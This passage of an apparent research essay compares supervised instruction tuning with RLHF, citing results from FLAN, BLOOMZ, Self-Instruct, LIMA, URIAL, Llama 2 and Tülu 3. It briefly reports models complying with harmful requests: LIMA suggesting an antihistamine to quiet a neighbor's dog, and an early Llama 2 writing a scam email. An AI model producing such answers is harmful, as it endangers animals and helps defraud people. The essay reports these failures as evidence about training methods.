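Some participants in the *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* discussion consider this a form of reinforcement learning anyway, and the mathematics gives them some support. Let the reward $R(x,y)$ be 1 if a rater gives answer $y$ the top score and 0 otherwise. REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms, samples answers from the model and adjusts its parameters in the direction

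$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

Answers with a reward of 0 contribute nothing to the update, which leaves an ordinary supervised update on the top-scoring answers. If the answers are fresh samples from the model being trained, a step of supervised learning on the best ones is also a step of reinforcement learning.

The equivalence no longer holds once the model changes but the set of answers stays the same. PPO keeps generating and scoring new answers from the current model, so the model can learn from its latest mistakes and surpass the best answers in the original set. A commenter who objected to calling FeedME reinforcement learning argued that if every sufficiently good answer gets the same top score, nothing trains the model to do better than a typical answer in that group. FeedME also discards the bad answers,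 whereas PPO can use low scores to make such answers less likely.

RLHF Book's *Lecture 2*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, places rejection sampling, a close relative of FeedME, halfway between instruction tuning and RLHF. It presents instruction tuning, reward models and rejection sampling together as "a natural step before full RLHF". In rejection sampling, a reward model scores many answers and the developer fine-tunes on the best. FeedME, as OpenAI describes it, is simpler because people score the answers directly.

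FeedME doesn't count as RLHF if RLHF means training against a reward model by reinforcement learning. But a world without RLHF still might not have had text-davinci-002. According to OpenAI, the deployed models used the same human feedback data as the RLHF models. Contractors entered their scores from 1 to 7 in the same software they used to rank answers for the reward model. OpenAI could therefore develop FeedME as a by-product of its RLHF project at little extra cost.

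FeedME may also have copied RLHF models directly. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* reports that Jan Leike, when asked where the highly rated answers came from, said "a mix of previously trained models", with probably very few from base models. He didn't say whether any of those models had been trained with PPO. If many had, text-davinci-002 was partly distilled from them, learning by imitation what they had learned by reinforcement. If the answers came mostly from models trained on demonstrations, text-davinci-002 would be much better evidence of what a lab could do without RLHF.

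A company with a model and a few dozen raters can generate several answers to each request, keep the good ones and train on them. This method is simple enough that someone would probably have tried it. It requires no expertise in reinforcement learning and avoids the unstable training that Ouyang and colleagues encountered with their largest reward models. So text-davinci-002 is good evidence that a commercial model could be steerable without itself being trained with PPO, but only moderate evidence about what labs would have built if nobody had worked on RLHF.

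The early instruct models avoid most of this uncertainty because OpenAI trained them on demonstrations alone. No one has published win rates for them, but customers evidently found them worth using. After removing near-duplicates and limiting the number from each customer, OpenAI still had more than 47,000 prompts that people had typed into these models, which it used to train and check InstructGPT.

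## Did the larger projects of 2022 close the gap?

Between October and December 2022, five projects outside OpenAI extended instruction tuning. Google, BigScience and Meta scaled up the approach behind FLAN and T0, using more research datasets and mostly larger models. Their test scores rose, but most of their data was still short answers to research tasks, and none of the three showed that its models had matched InstructGPT on ordinary requests. Two smaller projects, Self-Instruct and Unnatural Instructions, used language models to write the training tasks. In a small test on user-style requests, Self-Instruct came close to one of OpenAI's instruct models without using human feedback.

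### Flan-PaLM and Flan-T5

In October 2022 Google tuned PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters and T5 models with up to 11 billion. The training data covered 1,836 tasks, compared with 62 datasets for the original FLAN. According to *The Flan Collection*, Google combined the FLAN data, T0's public pool of prompts and Super-NaturalInstructions, and added datasets for reasoning, dialogue and programming.

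Some of the new examples included worked reasoning, known as a chain of thought. For the question "How many eggs are in five boxes of six?", an ordinary target is "30", while a chain-of-thought target is "Each box holds six eggs, and 5 × 6 = 30. The answer is 30." Google also mixed prompts that contained solved examples with prompts that didn't. Researchers had expected a trade-off between the two, but in tests on a 3-billion-parameter T5, the mixture improved performance both with and without solved examples. InstructGPT's training data had contained a similar mixture, though OpenAI hadn't studied its effect.

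*Better Language Models Without Massive Compute* (Wei and Tay, 2022) reports that tuning the largest PaLM took only 0.2% of the compute used to pretrain it. The table shows what tuning added on two difficult tests, using scores compiled in *OPT-IML* (Iyer, Lin and colleagues at Meta, 2022). MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard has 23 tasks on which PaLM had done worse than people.

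| Model | MMLU, before tuning | MMLU, after | BIG-Bench Hard, before | BIG-Bench Hard, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 11B (Google) | 25.9 | 54.9 | 29.5 | 45.3 |
| PaLM, 62B (Google) | 55.1 | 59.6 | 37.4 | 47.5 |
| PaLM, 540B (Google) | 71.3 | 73.5 | 49.1 | 57.9 |
| OPT, 175B (Meta) | 34.2 | 47.1 | 30.2 | 35.7 |

Instruction tuning raised T5 from chance on MMLU to roughly the level of an untuned PaLM more than five times its size. The largest PaLM gained only two points on MMLU, but it beat OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which scored 64.5 on MMLU and 48.6 on BIG-Bench Hard, so Google was not behind on this kind of test. But the prompts included five solved examples for MMLU and three for BIG-Bench Hard, so the scores don't show how well a model handles a request without examples.

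*The Flan Collection* compares the data more cleanly by training the same 3-billion-parameter T5 on each collection. Without solved examples in the prompt, the model scored 50.3 on MMLU when trained on the new collection, 41.4 on the original FLAN data, and 35.6 on Super-NaturalInstructions. Removing the reversed tasks, such as writing a question to fit an answer, lowered the new collection's score to 41.7, a bigger drop than removing the chain-of-thought data caused. This fits the idea that models learn to attend to instructions when similar material comes with different requests, though MMLU doesn't test that directly.

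Google also had people judge answers to open-ended prompts, which is closer to OpenAI's test on customers' requests. Flan tuning improved usability on such prompts, including requests for creative writing and explanations, according to *A New Open Source Flan 20B with UL2*, a release post for a later Flan model. The post sets this improvement against the method's main limitation, which is that most training tasks are academic and have short answers.

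An untuned model is easy to beat, however. Ouyang and colleagues had already found that raters preferred GPT-3 tuned on FLAN data to untuned GPT-3. Google's result doesn't show whether training on 1,836 tasks narrowed the gap that mattered, which was between the FLAN-tuned model and one trained on contractors' demonstrations.

Flan-PaLM and Flan-T5 used no human feedback. *The Flan Collection* says this was because little feedback data was public and instruction tuning alone already showed promise on open-ended requests. It leaves open how far the method could go without "expensive human response demonstrations or ratings".

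### BLOOMZ, mT0 and OPT-IML

In its next project, BigScience tuned two families of models on research tasks in 46 languages (Sutawika, Biderman and colleagues, 2022, *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*). Its own BLOOM, with up to 176 billion parameters, became BLOOMZ, and Google's mT5, with up to 13 billion, became mT0. BigScience tuned BLOOM on 13 billion tokens, nearly 4% as many as it used in pretraining.

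The main finding was that instruction tuning carries over between languages. Training BLOOM on English tasks alone improved its scores for completing sentences in other languages by more than 50%. As with T0, an encoder-decoder model did best for its size. The 13-billion-parameter mT0 beat the 176-billion-parameter BLOOMZ on the held-out tasks.

The project also found that training on short answers hurt performance on tasks that need longer ones. As tuning went on, scores on classification and similar tasks kept rising, but scores on translation and summarization jumped at first and then fell. On a set of programming problems, BLOOMZ wrote solutions with 70% fewer characters than BLOOM's and solved 12.1% on the first try, compared with 15.5% for BLOOM.

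Most of the training answers were single sentences, and BigScience had also adjusted the loss so that long answers wouldn't dominate. For an answer with $T$ tokens, it divided the usual loss by $T$:

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

A one-word answer therefore counted as much as a long translation. Giving more weight to long tasks helped slightly, but Sutawika and colleagues found that a cruder fix worked better. They set a minimum length for the model's answers, and its score on a translation task rose by 9 BLEU points. The model could evidently write more but had learned to stop too soon. This is almost the reverse of GPT-3's problem, and it would be just as obvious to someone who asked for a detailed explanation. In one published failure, mT0 answered a request for an explanation with a question.

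Meta's OPT-IML combined eight collections containing 1,991 tasks. Iyer and colleagues tuned OPT, Meta's counterpart to GPT-3, at 30 and 175 billion parameters. The larger model trained for 72 hours on 128 Nvidia A100 chips, using about 2 billion tokens, or 0.6% of the number used in pretraining. Its average zero-shot accuracy on 14 standard tasks rose from 61.4% to 68.2%. With up to 32 solved examples in the prompt, the average was 69.9% before tuning and 70.3% after, so tuning mostly provided a gain that the examples could already provide.

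Meta's team added dialogues from the training data for BlenderBot 3, Meta's chatbot, as 0.5% of the mixture, partly to see whether this would "induce chat-bot behaviors". The average zero-shot score in development tests fell from 46.0 to 44.8. The model got worse at giving answers in the exact format a task required, such as a single word from a list, and the team left dialogue out of the final version.

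Dropping the dialogues was a reasonable decision for a project measured by research tests. Keeping to a requested format is part of following instructions, and the dialogues were mostly small talk about things like cats and jobs, so they may not have produced a useful assistant anyway. But they were the only training data aimed at chat, and the researchers dropped them because they lowered scores on tasks that had little to do with chat. The researchers published no ratings of the model's conversations.

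Like Google's models, BLOOMZ, mT0 and OPT-IML used no RLHF. They are good evidence that large labs and open collaborations could make steerable models for research-style tasks without it. But they were still trained on the kinds of task that OpenAI had found were only a small part of what its customers wanted.

### Self-Instruct

Writing training tasks by hand is slow, and researchers tend to write the kinds of task they already study. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write the tasks and answers instead. Yizhong Wang had also led Super-NaturalInstructions, so the two projects came from the same academic line of work.

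The method is a loop:

1. **Write seed tasks.** The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example. Only 25 were classification tasks.
2. **Generate instructions.** The program picks eight instructions, usually six written by people and two by GPT-3, and lists them as Task 1 to Task 8. The prompt ends with "Task 9:", and GPT-3 continues the list.
3. **Generate inputs and answers.** GPT-3 sees solved examples of other tasks, then writes an input and an answer for the new one. For classification tasks it writes the label first and then a matching input. Otherwise it tends to produce inputs that all have the same label, such as only grammatical sentences for a task about spotting errors.
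4. **Filter.** The program keeps a new instruction only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing one is below 0.7. It also drops instructions that mention things like images, and examples that are duplicated or obviously malformed.
5. **Repeat, then fine-tune.** The surviving tasks join the pool for the next round. At the end, the researchers fine-tune GPT-3 on the whole collection.

The second step takes advantage of GPT-3's habit of following a request with more requests, which is exactly what the researchers want here.

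The loop produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples. Generating them cost about $600, and fine-tuning cost $338. In a sample of 200 examples, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were correct and acceptable. GPT-3 could still learn the general form of a response from the flawed answers, since most were in the right format or partly correct.

On the Super-NaturalInstructions test tasks, given a definition of each task but no solved examples, GPT-3 scored 6.8 before tuning and 39.9 after. OpenAI's text-davinci-001 scored 40.8. Training GPT-3 on the Super-NaturalInstructions data gave a higher score, 49.5, as one would expect when training and test tasks share a format.

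The more relevant test used 252 new instructions based on practical uses, such as writing emails, social media posts and programs. Two of the researchers rated the answers without knowing which model had written them. When answers with only minor flaws were counted as acceptable, the Self-Instruct model was 5 percentage points behind text-davinci-001. It was well ahead of copies of GPT-3 tuned on T0 or Super-NaturalInstructions data. Since these copies started from the same base model as the Self-Instruct model and trained on a similar number of examples, most of the difference probably came from the kinds of task in the data.

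This test still favored Self-Instruct. The same research group wrote the seed tasks and the test instructions, and the seeds were more like the test instructions than like the Super-NaturalInstructions tasks. Agreement between the two raters was moderate (0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). OpenAI's customers might have asked for different things, and the test included only single-turn requests.

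Text-davinci-001 was also a FeedME model, not an RLHF one. Wang and colleagues chose it as their main comparison because its supervised training was closest to their own. They found text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 better. Self-Instruct therefore came close to OpenAI's older supervised model, but not to the best model OpenAI offered by the end of 2022.

### Did the generated data depend on human feedback?

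Self-Instruct generated its main dataset with "davinci", the original GPT-3 without instruction tuning, which had been available to outside researchers since 2020. The dataset therefore did not depend on human ratings. If OpenAI's instruct models had written the data, the project would be weak evidence about a world without RLHF, because it would have copied behavior that people had already trained into those models.

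In one side experiment, the researchers had text-davinci-003, an RLHF model, rewrite all the answers, then trained GPT-3 on the new versions. This improved its results on the 252 instructions by 10%. They describe this as distillation. The gain shows how valuable better answers were, but human writers might have supplied them too.

In *Unnatural Instructions*, Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022) took a similar approach but used text-davinci-002. They gave it three tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions and had it write a fourth. With only 15 tasks, in five sets of three, they generated 68,478 examples, and rewording the instructions raised the total to 240,670.

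An 11-billion-parameter T5 trained on 64,000 of the generated examples did almost as well on the Super-NaturalInstructions test as one trained on the same number of human-made examples, scoring 51.9 against 54.0. It did better on LMentry, a test of simple language skills, scoring 42.0 against 34.6. The generated examples cost about 2 cents each, while the researchers estimated that human annotation cost 50 cents or more per example.

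Because text-davinci-002 was a FeedME model, *Unnatural Instructions* inherited something from human ratings and possibly from RLHF. To see how much that mattered, Honovich and colleagues used the original GPT-3 for part or all of the work, training T5 on 2,000 examples each time:

| Model that wrote the instructions and inputs | Model that wrote the answers | ROUGE-L after training |
|---|---|---|
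| text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | 48.7 |
| GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 | 44.2 |
| GPT-3 | GPT-3 | 4.1 |

GPT-3 could generate useful tasks, but training a model on its answers gave very poor results. The researchers concluded that writing the answers seems to require some instruction tuning, which appears to contradict *Self-Instruct*.

The difference probably comes from how each team prompted GPT-3 for answers. In *Unnatural Instructions*, GPT-3 received an instruction and an input followed by "Output:", with no solved examples. It often began with the right answer but then failed to stop and added irrelevant text. In *Self-Instruct*, the prompt included solved examples, and the program cut off the text when GPT-3 started a new task. *Unnatural Instructions* suggests that cleaning up the outputs might have solved its problem. A model trained with human feedback made the job easier, but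 *Self-Instruct* shows that researchers could manage without one.

### Research tasks against open-ended requests

Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) later compared most of these datasets in *How Far Can Camels Go?* by tuning a separate copy of Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on each. They tested every copy on MMLU and on 805 open-ended instructions. GPT-4 judged whether each open-ended answer was better than one from text-davinci-003, OpenAI's PPO-trained model.

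| Training data | MMLU | Win rate against text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | not tested |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.7 | 4.2% |
| Flan 2022 collection | 50.6 | 3.2% |
| Self-Instruct | 30.4 | 5.0% |
| Unnatural Instructions | 46.4 | 8.4% |
| Open Assistant (conversations written by people) | 43.3 | 58.1% |

Training on the Flan collection gave the best MMLU score of any single dataset the team tried, but the worst win rate. This supports OpenAI's explanation that research datasets contain the wrong mix of tasks, and suggests that adding more such tasks didn't fix the problem.

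Self-Instruct's 5.0% looks surprisingly poor next to its earlier results, especially since its own 252 test instructions were among the 805. But the opponent was stronger this time, and the judge, GPT-4, has a known bias toward long, varied answers. Answers in the Self-Instruct data are on average only about a seventh as long as those in Open Assistant. The original raters judged whether an answer did the job, which a short answer often does. The table therefore makes the short-answer models look worse than they were, but a user who wanted a full reply would have noticed the same difference.

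The Flan, Self-Instruct and Unnatural Instructions data also contained only single exchanges. Training on this data included no examples of follow-up questions, which a chat model must handle all the time.

### What became of the FLAN data

In 2023, Wang and colleagues still included the Flan collection in the training data for their assistant, Tülu. Several open models of 2025 and 2026 use it at an earlier stage, called mid-training or annealing, which comes after most of pretraining but before developers turn the model into an assistant. During this stage, developers train the model on a smaller, higher-quality mixture of data while gradually lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model.

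*The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes adding Flan data in this stage after trials with several mixtures. The mid-training pool for the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 included 17 billion FLAN tokens, which made up 11% to 17% of the samples used, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). *Olmo 3* (2025) reports a smaller share, 5 billion of 100 billion tokens. Those 5 billion tokens are still about 20 times as many as Google used to tune the original FLAN. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model mid-trained on the Olmo 3 mixture with changes only to some science and reasoning data, so the model presumably used the FLAN data too.

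Developers now use FLAN data mainly to improve a base model's general skills. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) groups Olmo 3's version of FLAN with paraphrased training data from standard benchmarks, and describes adding similar data in both languages. Because FLAN contains so many research datasets, the OLMo 2 developers had to remove material that overlapped with their tests. Olmo 3's mid-training mixture also includes about a billion tokens from Tulu 3, a newer assistant-training dataset, so even instruction data made for assistants is now used before the assistant stage.

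## Can supervised training alone produce a good chat assistant?

After ChatGPT's release, researchers built many assistants without reinforcement learning. The best of these experiments suggest that a strong base model needs only about a thousand good examples to answer most requests well, and a few dozen sample conversations to hold a conversation over several turns. Training on preferences then makes people like its answers considerably more. But because this work all followed ChatGPT, and much of it borrowed from ChatGPT in some way, it is easy to overestimate what labs could have done without ChatGPT.

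### Alpaca, Vicuna and distillation

In early 2023 two projects seemed to show that almost anyone could make a chatbot like ChatGPT. Both used ordinary supervised fine-tuning on LLaMA, a family of base models that Meta had released to researchers that February. Stanford trained Alpaca on 52,000 instructions and answers that an OpenAI model had generated by much the same method as Self-Instruct. Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT that people had posted on the website ShareGPT, and claimed that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

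However, the OpenAI models that wrote the answers had learned from human feedback, so the models trained on those answers learned raters' preferences indirectly. Without RLHF, Vicuna's developers would have had no ChatGPT conversations to copy. Distillation shows that supervised learning can turn a base model into an assistant given suitable answers to train on, but it doesn't show where those answers would have come from without RLHF.

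It is also unclear how much of a chat model's ability another model gains by training on its output. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. About 70 crowdworkers then compared these models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote which answer. They judged roughly 70% of the best imitation model's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

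The copies of ChatGPT did no better than untuned LLaMA, and sometimes did worse, on tests with checkable answers in general knowledge, facts from Wikipedia and programming. Adding more conversations to the training data didn't help. When the researchers asked a copy how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, it gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that the copies had learned ChatGPT's style but not its accuracy, and that crowdworkers without expert knowledge missed the errors.

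A larger base model helped far more than extra conversations. This fits the view that an assistant's knowledge comes mostly from pretraining. It also means that a high win rate in any such study is better evidence that a model sounds like an assistant than that its answers are right.

### LIMA's thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) avoided distillation in *LIMA* by training on human-written text. They took 400 answers from Stack Exchange, 200 articles from wikiHow, 150 pieces of fiction from Reddit and 50 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions, and wrote another 200 examples themselves. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on these 1,000 examples, without preference comparisons or a reward model.

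Crowdworkers compared the result with other assistants on 300 prompts, most of them written by the researchers:

| Compared with | LIMA's answer was better or about equal |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI, RLHF) | 65% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, RLHF) | 43% |

These figures count ties in LIMA's favor, and the models had different base models, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. The comparison with Alpaca is better controlled because the researchers trained the same LLaMA model on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, which a feedback-trained model had written. Raters tended to prefer LIMA, which was trained on a much smaller set of careful human writing.

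The researchers also checked 50 of LIMA's answers by hand. They rated 25 excellent and 19 acceptable, while the other six failed to do what the prompt asked. By that measure, LIMA is steerable. It did about as well on a small set of requests unlike anything in its training data, failing 20% of them.

LIMA had more trouble with conversation. It had trained only on single exchanges, and in six of ten test conversations it failed to follow the prompt within three turns. The researchers then added 30 sample dialogues, ten of their own and 20 adapted from comments on Stack Exchange, and trained the model again. Failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Ten conversations is a tiny test, and the researchers graded it themselves, but the improvement is too large to dismiss. FLAN and T0 had no such dialogues in their training data, though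 any lab could have written these 30 in an afternoon or two.

LIMA was weakest at refusing harmful requests, and a cautious company would not have released it to the public in that state. Its training data contained only 13 examples of refusals or partial refusals. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. When a user asked what to slip into a neighbor's dog's food to keep it quiet, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and began explaining how to give it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their model is less robust than a commercial product, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt can produce a bad answer.

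LIMA still depended on ChatGPT in one respect, because the researchers wrote their answers in the style of a helpful AI assistant a few months after ChatGPT had made that style familiar. They found that a consistent format, usually a brief acknowledgment of the question followed by the answer, improved the model. People writing demonstrations in 2021 would have had to work this out themselves, although OpenAI's contractors were already doing something similar.

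OpenAI had used its reward model to decide when to stop training its supervised baseline, because the loss on new examples was misleading. Zhou and colleagues had the same problem and chose their final model by reading answers to 50 prompts they had set aside, which a lab without a reward model could also have done.

### Conversations written by volunteers

OpenAssistant was an open project that asked the public to write both sides of conversations with an imaginary assistant. More than 13,500 volunteers took part, and *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that they produced most of a dataset of 161,443 messages in 35 languages. Volunteers also rated messages and ranked alternative replies, so the project could train both supervised and RLHF models.

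The results were mixed on three tests: an Elo rating for chat, OpenAI's own collection of tests, and a test of programming.

| Model | Chat rating (Elo) | OpenAI Evals | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B, supervised | 979 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| LLaMA 30B, RLHF | 1068 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Falcon 40B, supervised on top-ranked conversations | 1192 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| ChatGPT | 1110 | 0.87 | 0.72 |

RLHF raised LLaMA's chat rating by 89 points, which corresponds to winning about 63% of comparisons, but didn't improve the other two scores. Kilcher and colleagues suspect this was partly because their reward model was trained on rankings of human-written messages, whereas OpenAI's was trained on rankings of the model's own outputs. The experiment is therefore a poor test of how much RLHF can add.

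A supervised model based on Falcon, an open model from Abu Dhabi, had a higher chat rating than ChatGPT but did far worse on everything else. Its training used some human feedback, because the researchers kept only the conversations that volunteers had ranked highest. This method resembles FeedME, except that people wrote the answers.

OpenAssistant's data is mostly free of text from RLHF models. About 5% of the messages are synthetic, and the researchers acknowledge that some volunteers may have used automated tools. In a 2023 comparison by Wang and colleagues, models trained on this data did far better on open-ended requests than models trained on the research datasets. However, ChatGPT's fame probably helped to recruit the volunteers, so it might have been harder to find them in a world without ChatGPT.

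### How little tuning a base model needs

Some researchers asked whether a base model needs instruction tuning at all. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) left the model's weights unchanged and put about 1,000 tokens of text before each request. The text described a helpful assistant and gave three sample questions with answers. They called this method URIAL.

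They tested it on 1,000 requests, 200 of them designed to draw out harmful answers. GPT-4 scored the answers to the other 800 from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, and ChatGPT scored the answers to the 200 for safety. The table gives the average across all six qualities.

| Base model | Request alone | With URIAL | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
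| Mistral, 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 (supervised) |
| Llama 2, 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |

ChatGPT scored 4.75 on the same test. The differences at the top of the scale are small, and the researchers say tuning may still be necessary for programming, mathematics and agents. But a prompt evidently brought out most of what these base models needed to answer ordinary requests.

The prompt drew heavily on models trained with RLHF. Lin and colleagues modeled the sample answers on the friendly, list-filled style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and adapted the description of the assistant from Llama 2's chat version. When they gave the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 plain sample answers and no description, its average score was only 3.18. The judges were also OpenAI models, which may favor answers that resemble their own. URIAL is therefore good evidence that the base model already had the ability,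 but weaker evidence that someone would have found the right prompt without an existing assistant to copy.

The same paper compared Llama 2's chat version with its base model by having the chat version write replies, then checking how the base model ranked each token. The chat model's token was the base model's top-ranked option 78% of the time and among its top three 92% of the time. Most of the differences were in words of style and caution, such as "However" and "sorry".

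This measurement makes tuning look more superficial than it is. At every step, the base model continues the tuned model's text, so its own mistakes never accumulate. A reply that opens with "I'm sorry, but" will probably end as a refusal whichever model finishes it, and choosing that opening is the difficult part. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, compare this to chess, where a weak program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves and still be unable to identify which of the others to change.

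Hewitt and colleagues ran a more revealing experiment. They removed the instructions from LIMA's training data and trained models on the answers alone. Instead of the usual loss, $-\log P_\theta(y \mid x)$, they minimized $-\log P_\theta(y)$, which leaves out the instruction $x$. Nothing in this training connects a request to its answer. The models followed instructions anyway. A language model judged them against models trained on the full examples:

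| Training | Llama 2, 7B: win rate | OLMo, 7B: win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA answers without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Math word problems only | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems only | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Chess games only | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The likely explanation is that a base model can already match answers to instructions. The researchers tested whether models gave a higher probability to an instruction's own answer than to a good answer to a different instruction. The untuned Llama 2 did so 80% of the time, slightly more often than the tuned version.

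An example with invented numbers shows why that is enough. Suppose that after "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", a base model gives a probability of 1% to a tiramisu recipe, 0.01% to an answer on some other subject and the remaining 98.99% to further requests. Now suppose that training makes everything that looks like an answer 1,000 times as likely relative to the rest. The recipe's share becomes

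$$\frac{1000 \times 0.01}{1000 \times 0.01 + 1000 \times 0.0001 + 0.9899} \approx 90\%.$$

The training only had to favor answers in general, and the base model supplied the right one.

Three handwritten rules even gave Llama 2 a 24.4% win rate without further training. One made the model more likely to stop as its reply grew longer, another penalized repetition, and the third changed the probabilities of 15 tokens.

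These experiments used no training text from RLHF models, apart from whatever the base models had already seen. They are strong evidence that a good base model is easy to make steerable, but much weaker evidence about chat-ready assistants. The opponent was a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about a thousand examples, and a model that wins 24% of the time against it still gives many bad answers.

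### Why Meta turned to RLHF

Meta had the money to try both supervised training and RLHF at scale. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that many on the team at first preferred supervised data, and that reinforcement learning seemed "a somewhat shadowy field" to language researchers. If OpenAI had not shown that RLHF worked, a team with these preferences would probably have stayed with supervised training for longer.

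The team started with Google's Flan data, then found that millions of examples from outside sources lacked the quality and variety needed for dialogue. It set them aside and paid for 27,540 new demonstrations, which gave notably better results. When the researchers compared 180 human answers with answers from the supervised model, the model's were often just as good. Collecting more demonstrations seemed a poor use of annotators' time, so the team shifted its effort to collecting comparisons between answers.

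The researchers give two reasons why comparisons worked better. Annotators vary in how well they write, and a supervised model learns to imitate their bad answers along with their good ones. A supervised model also can't easily surpass the best writers it learns from, while people can recognize a better answer than they could have written. Both reasons are plausible, but Meta's RLHF models also had far more human work behind them, which could also explain the result. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons, about 50 for every demonstration.

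Most of the rounds of training that followed didn't use PPO. Until the fourth of five RLHF versions, Meta relied on rejection sampling, which is supervised training on the answers that the reward model scores highest. By the third version, Meta's reward models scored Llama 2's chat model above ChatGPT, but they had also been used to train it, so the comparison favors Llama 2. In the final test with human raters, which included no programming or reasoning questions, the largest model beat ChatGPT on 36% of prompts and tied on 31.5%. Meta could therefore probably have made a competitive assistant without PPO, but its method would still have depended on a reward model.

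The team collected only a few thousand demonstrations for harmful requests before switching entirely to RLHF. An early supervised version wrote a scam email requesting $10,000 when asked, while the final version refused. The final version had gone through several more rounds of training, so the example doesn't show that more demonstrations would have failed.

### Scores after each stage

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for the same models before and after each stage of training, which helps show what each stage contributes. The team, mostly at the Allen Institute, trained three sizes of Llama 3.1, Meta's 2024 base model, in three stages.

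The first was supervised fine-tuning on about 939,000 prompts. The second was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred ($y_w$) and one rejected ($y_l$). The basic version minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

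where $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage and β sets how strongly the training holds it to that starting point. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. DPO needs no separate reward model and no new outputs during training, but its inventors derived it from the objective used in RLHF.

The third stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model earned a reward only when a program confirmed that its answer was correct, for example by checking that a math solution reached the right number. This stage used no human preferences.

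The table reports three scores separately because a single average would hide the differences between them. Chat preference is the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model as judge and corrects for answer length. Precise instructions measures how well a model follows requests that a program can check, such as "write exactly three paragraphs". The safety score is the average of six tests.

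| Model and stage | Chat preference | Precise instructions | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, supervised | 12.4 | 72.8 | 93.1 |
| 8B, after DPO | 33.5 | 81.1 | 87.2 |
| 8B, after reinforcement learning | 34.5 | 82.4 | 85.5 |
| 70B, supervised | 26.3 | 82.1 | 94.4 |
| 70B, after DPO | 49.6 | 82.6 | 89.0 |
| 70B, after reinforcement learning | 49.8 | 83.2 | 88.3 |
| 405B, supervised | 30.4 | 82.4 | 87.7 |
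| 405B, after DPO | 49.8 | 85.0 | 85.5 |
| 405B, after reinforcement learning | 51.4 | 86.0 | 86.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI, January 2024) | 38.7 | 66.9 | 69.1 |

Preference training raised the judge's scores by far the most, adding about 20 points at every model size. It improved the following of precise instructions much less, except in the smallest model, and safety scores fell. Reinforcement learning changed little here, which is unsurprising for a stage aimed at mathematics and checkable instructions.

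The supervised 70-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3.5 Turbo, a later version of the model behind ChatGPT, on precise instructions and safety, but lost on chat preference. That loss matters a great deal if ChatGPT succeeded because of the qualities raters preferred, but less if people mainly needed a model that followed instructions and refused unsafe requests, which supervised training had already provided.

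Supervised data can also teach specific behavior when it contains enough of the right examples. Lambert and colleagues retrained the 8-billion-parameter model without its safety data, and its safety score dropped from 93.1 to 74.7 while most other scores barely moved. Removing a set of prompts written for particular skills cut the score for following precise instructions from 72.8 to 53.6. The safety data contained about 111,000 prompts, compared with LIMA's 13, so LIMA may have had trouble with malicious requests because it had too few examples, rather than because of a limit of supervised training.

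But Tülu 3's supervised stage is partly distillation. GPT-4o wrote many of the answers, and another 100,000 prompts came from real users' conversations with GPT-4, so the supervised results don't show what a lab could have achieved with human writing alone. The gain from DPO is also uncertain, because language models both labeled the preferences and judged the chat test. The training may have taught the models to write answers that such judges rate highly.

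Later open models kept the same three stages. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) applied them to base models whose pretraining data is also public, and found the results competitive with GPT-3.5 Turbo. This shows that the recipe works without Meta's undisclosed pretraining data, though it still relies on feedback-trained models.

### The hindsight problem
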